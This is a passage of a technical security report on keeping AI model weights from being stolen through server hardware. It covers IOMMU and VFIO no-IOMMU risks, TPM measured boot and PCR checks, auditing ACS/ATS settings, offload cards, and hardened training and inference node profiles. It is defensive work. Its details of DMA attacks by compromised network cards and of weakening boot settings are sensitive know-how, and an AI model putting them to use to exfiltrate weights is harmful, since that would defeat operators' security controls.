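VFIO normally requires an IOMMU, because a program that controls a device could otherwise make it read or write any physical address. Its no-IOMMU mode removes this requirement for machines that lack an IOMMU. Some high-speed networking and storage programs use this mode to operate devices without a kernel driver.

The mode is available only if the kernel was built with `CONFIG_VFIO_NOIOMMU` and the `enable_unsafe_noiommu_mode` parameter is switched on. The program also needs the `CAP_SYS_RAWIO` privilege, which root normally has. Using the mode marks the kernel as tainted, which warns developers that it may no longer be reliable.

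None of these safeguards stops root, and lockdown is supposed to keep even root from altering the kernel. Coquelin (2021), in *[PATCH] vfio*, proposed blocking the mode under lockdown. Williamson, VFIO's maintainer, agreed that the mode was "clearly an integrity risk" and supported blocking it. But in December 2023 Blank, a Debian developer, found that the kernel still lacked the check. Debian had enabled the mode on Arm machines more than six years earlier, and Blank planned to disable it in all supported kernels.

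Kernel developers have since extended the mode. Pan (2026), in *[PATCH v9 6/6] Documentation*, describes support for VFIO's newer interface, including a function that gives a program the physical address of its buffer. Programs previously needed workarounds to find this address. Gunthorpe accepted the patches on 14 July 2026. A May version of the patches checks for `CAP_SYS_RAWIO` but does not check for lockdown.

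In that version, the mode is available only for devices that no IOMMU manages. A server with the IOMMU in pass-through should therefore block it for its PCIe cards, while a server with the IOMMU off could allow it, which is another reason to prefer pass-through to "off".

The surest way to ban VFIO's no-IOMMU mode is to build the kernel without `CONFIG_VFIO_NOIOMMU`. Some people use the mode inside virtual machines, where the real IOMMU may still confine the device. A reply in *Avoiding VFIO NOIOMMU taint in safe situations* recommends giving the virtual machine a virtual IOMMU instead.

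### Measuring the boot settings

Root can also edit the boot options and restart the server with weaker settings. Measured boot does not prevent this, but it lets another machine detect the change before sending any weights.

It relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a chosen value to one of the PCRs that record the boot. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with a new measurement:

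PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ H(data))

Here H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two values. Changing `iommu.strict=1` to `iommu=pt` in the measured options changes the final value. Software that runs later cannot restore the expected value without restarting the machine.

The register that holds the boot options depends on the boot software. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* assigns the options and commands from GRUB, a common boot loader, to PCR 8. The files that GRUB reads, including the kernel, go into PCR 9, and the Secure Boot state goes into PCR 7.

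An operator can also put the kernel and its options into one signed file, a unified kernel image. According to systemd's boot stub manual, Secure Boot then prevents anyone from overriding the built-in options. The tool documented in *systemd-measure(1)* calculates the expected value of PCR 11 for such an image. If the boot stub accepts options from outside the image, it records them in PCR 12.

A key server can use these values to protect stored weights. It asks the TPM for a signed report and releases the decryption key only if the values match an approved configuration. A flaw in Amazon's Attestable AMIs, which are virtual machine images whose contents a customer can verify, showed that the key server has to check every relevant register. With Secure Boot off, someone who could edit the machine's boot data could add an option that disabled checks on the main file system. According to Miggo's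 copy of the security advisory, only PCR 12 recorded the change, and PCR 4 stayed the same. A key policy that ignored PCR 12 would have accepted the altered machine.

Measured boot covers only how the server started. If root later changes an IOMMU group to `identity`, the PCRs stay the same, so the operator also has to inspect the running server.

### Auditing a running server

| Check | Where to look | What it shows | What it cannot show |
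|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU active | `/sys/class/iommu` | Whether Linux has found and started an IOMMU | Whether it translates addresses, since pass-through servers have entries too |
| Domain type | The `type` file of each group in `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups` | `DMA`, `DMA-FQ` or `identity` | Which pages are mapped, or whether traffic bypasses the IOMMU |
| ACS | The `ACSCtl` line from `lspci -vvv` | Which controls are on at a port | Whether the IOMMU groups still match those controls |
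| ATS | The `ATSCtl` line from `lspci -vvv` | Whether the card reports ATS as on | Whether a hostile card sends translated requests anyway |
| Peer memory | `nvidia_peermem` in the list of loaded modules | Whether the older GPUDirect route is available | Whether programs share GPU memory through dma-buf |
| No-IOMMU mode | The VFIO parameter, and `noiommu-` names under `/dev/vfio` | Whether the mode is on or has a device attached | Whether someone used it before the last restart |
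| Lockdown | `/sys/kernel/security/lockdown` | Whether lockdown is on, and at which level | Whether an attacker has bypassed it |
| Faults | Kernel messages from the IOMMU driver | Requests that the IOMMU rejected | Requests that it allowed or never received |

The domain type is a better guide than the boot options to whether a server uses pass-through. LKDDb, a database of kernel build settings, describes a setting that makes pass-through the default, so a server may use it without having `iommu=pt` in its boot options.

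To check ACS, an auditor has to read the `ACSCtl` line, which shows the controls that are on at a port. The `ACSCap` line lists only the controls that the port supports. In NVIDIA's example from a Broadcom switch, the port supports six of the seven controls but has none of them on. The auditor needs root access to read these registers and has to check every port between the card and the root complex, since one port with redirect off may be enough to open a direct route.

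An auditor should also look for `pcie_acs_override` in the boot options. Yan's slides list this option, which comes from an unofficial kernel patch. It makes Linux treat devices as isolated, so the IOMMU group list can show isolation that the hardware doesn't enforce.

An empty fault log is weak evidence that no attack has occurred, because the IOMMU records no page faults in pass-through mode and never receives requests that stay within a PCIe switch. A hostile card could also avoid faults by accessing only pages already mapped for it.

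A stronger test is to install a test card in a spare server of the same model and have the card request an unmapped page. The request should fail and a fault should appear in the log. This test would catch faulty firmware like the kind Riot Games found. The operator would need to repeat it after firmware and kernel updates.

All the other checks rely on the server's kernel to report its state accurately. An attacker who controls the kernel can falsify every result, so an auditor should trust the results only on a server that has also passed measured boot.

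### Moving device control off the host

Cloud providers can also move the software that manages a server's devices onto separate cards. The provider's storage, networking and management software then runs on those cards, while customers' programs run on the main processor.

AWS describes its version in *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (2022). Nitro cards handle storage and networking, and one of them, the Nitro Controller, also manages the server. The cards have their own processors and run AWS's code. On a virtual server, a small hypervisor divides up the processor and memory and assigns the cards' virtual functions to customers. The hypervisor has no network connection of its own, and AWS employees cannot log in to it.

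A separate security chip on the motherboard controls access to the server's firmware, so a customer who rents a bare-metal server has root on the main processor but cannot rewrite that firmware. This addresses the problem that Eclypsium found at IBM. According to AWS, the chip also sits between the management controller and the processor's PCIe bus, and can block the connection between them. This should stop a compromised management controller from using DMA to read host memory.

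In 2023 the security company NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims and found no gaps in the design that would let AWS employees reach customers' data. The review covered the architecture, so it does not rule out flaws in the cards' code.

In Google's Titanium system, offload processors take over network and storage work, and a Titan security chip checks the firmware that starts the server.

Microsoft began with a narrower design. *Azure Accelerated Networking* (Firestone et al., 2018) describes network cards with a programmable chip between the host and the network. The host's software decides how to treat the first packet of a connection, and the chip applies that decision to the rest. Virtual machines can then use the card directly while the provider's network rules still apply. By then, Microsoft had put these cards in more than a million servers. A later system, Azure Boost, also moves storage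 and management work off the host, and uses a chip called Cerberus to check its firmware.

These designs protect the device's controls from root on the host, but they make security depend more on the card. If its IOMMU mappings are broad, an attacker who takes over the card can read the memory of every customer on the server. The designs also may not cover the fastest network in a GPU cluster. Azure's H100 servers, for example, use separate NVIDIA InfiniBand cards for traffic between GPUs, so the provider has to secure those cards too.

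### A bare-metal training node

Suppose a company trains a model on 64 GPUs in 16 GB300 nodes. The weights total 1,600 gigabytes and are split evenly, so each GPU holds 25 gigabytes. Every GPU has its own network card and exchanges data with other nodes through GPUDirect RDMA.

The operator leaves IOMMU translation on and uses NVIDIA's one-way ACS settings, which NVIDIA's `rdma_topo` tool writes into the GRUB configuration. The operator then restarts the node and, once the device drivers have loaded, runs `rdma_topo check` to confirm the settings. Because the settings are boot options, they work under lockdown, and the TPM records them in PCR 8. Nodes with the same hardware layout should need the same options, which makes an altered node easier to spot.

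If a network card is compromised, it can read the exposed memory of the GPU that shares its switch. At 400 gigabits a second, copying that GPU's 25 gigabytes of weights takes half a second. The IOMMU should block the card from reaching the other three GPUs and any host memory that the kernel hasn't mapped for it. With the IOMMU in pass-through mode, the card could reach the weights on all four of the node's GPUs, up to 100 gigabytes.

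The stricter limit may only delay the theft, though. In some training methods, each GPU briefly gathers the full weights of one layer at a time, so the card could copy the whole model over time. The card also normally carries weights between nodes, and if that traffic is unencrypted, it can keep a copy without making any improper memory requests.

The operator therefore has to control which card and firmware are installed and where the card can send data. Signed firmware and careful checks on replacement cards help with the installation. To limit where the card can send data, the training network should have no route to the internet, other cards should handle storage and logins, and the job should have its own InfiniBand partition. Where the software allows it, the job's programs should also register small staging buffers instead of whole blocks of weights.

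### An inference node

Now suppose the company runs a trained 500-gigabyte model on one server with eight H200 GPUs. The model fits in their combined 1,128 gigabytes of memory, and the GPUs exchange data over NVLink. The network carries only the encrypted model when the server starts, then users' requests and the model's answers.

In NVIDIA's example of such a server, each GPU shares a PCIe switch with an InfiniBand card. This node does not need those eight cards, so the operator can remove them. The server's Ethernet card is on a different branch of the PCIe tree from the GPUs.

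| Setting | Training node | Inference node |
|---|---|---|
| IOMMU | Translation, with delayed invalidation if strict mode is too slow | Translation with strict invalidation |
| ACS | One-way, so each card can reach its GPU | Redirect on at every port |
| ATS | Not supported over PCIe on Grace | Off, with `pci=noats` |
| RDMA | On, within the job's partition | Off |
| GPU memory sharing | dma-buf, without `nvidia-peermem` | None with the network card |
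| Outbound network | Fast, but only to other training nodes | Slow, with a limit set at the switch |
| Confidential computing | Impractical while it rules out GPUDirect RDMA | Available now |

The operator has to set this up deliberately, because NVIDIA's standard DGX software uses looser settings.

These settings slow the node little. If it generates 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second at about four bytes each, it sends 80 kilobytes, or less than 1 megabit, a second. Requests and encryption add to this, but a 25-gigabit network card can easily carry the total. Loading the model would take 160 seconds at full speed and about 230 if strict mode cut throughput by 30 per cent. This delay occurs only when the server loads a model.

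The network card receives encrypted weights, and the processor decrypts them into pages that the card cannot reach. A hostile card can read packet buffers and any data that shares their pages. It could also attack the network driver, as Thunderclap did, so the operator should keep that driver up to date. A remote peer has no registered memory to read.

The switch can also cap the node's outbound traffic, since answers use little bandwidth. At 10 megabits a second, sending out 500 gigabytes would take more than four and a half days, long enough for someone to notice. This cap wouldn't work on a training node because it would stop the job.

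The operator can also run the model in a confidential virtual machine to keep root from reading the weights, since losing GPUDirect RDMA doesn't matter here.

Some inference services don't fit this profile because they move large amounts of GPU data between servers. This happens when a model is too large for one server, or when one group of servers processes prompts and another generates answers. Those nodes need settings closer to the training node's. An operator who wants the stricter profile may therefore choose a smaller or more compressed model, or servers with more GPU memory, so that each copy of the model fits in one server.
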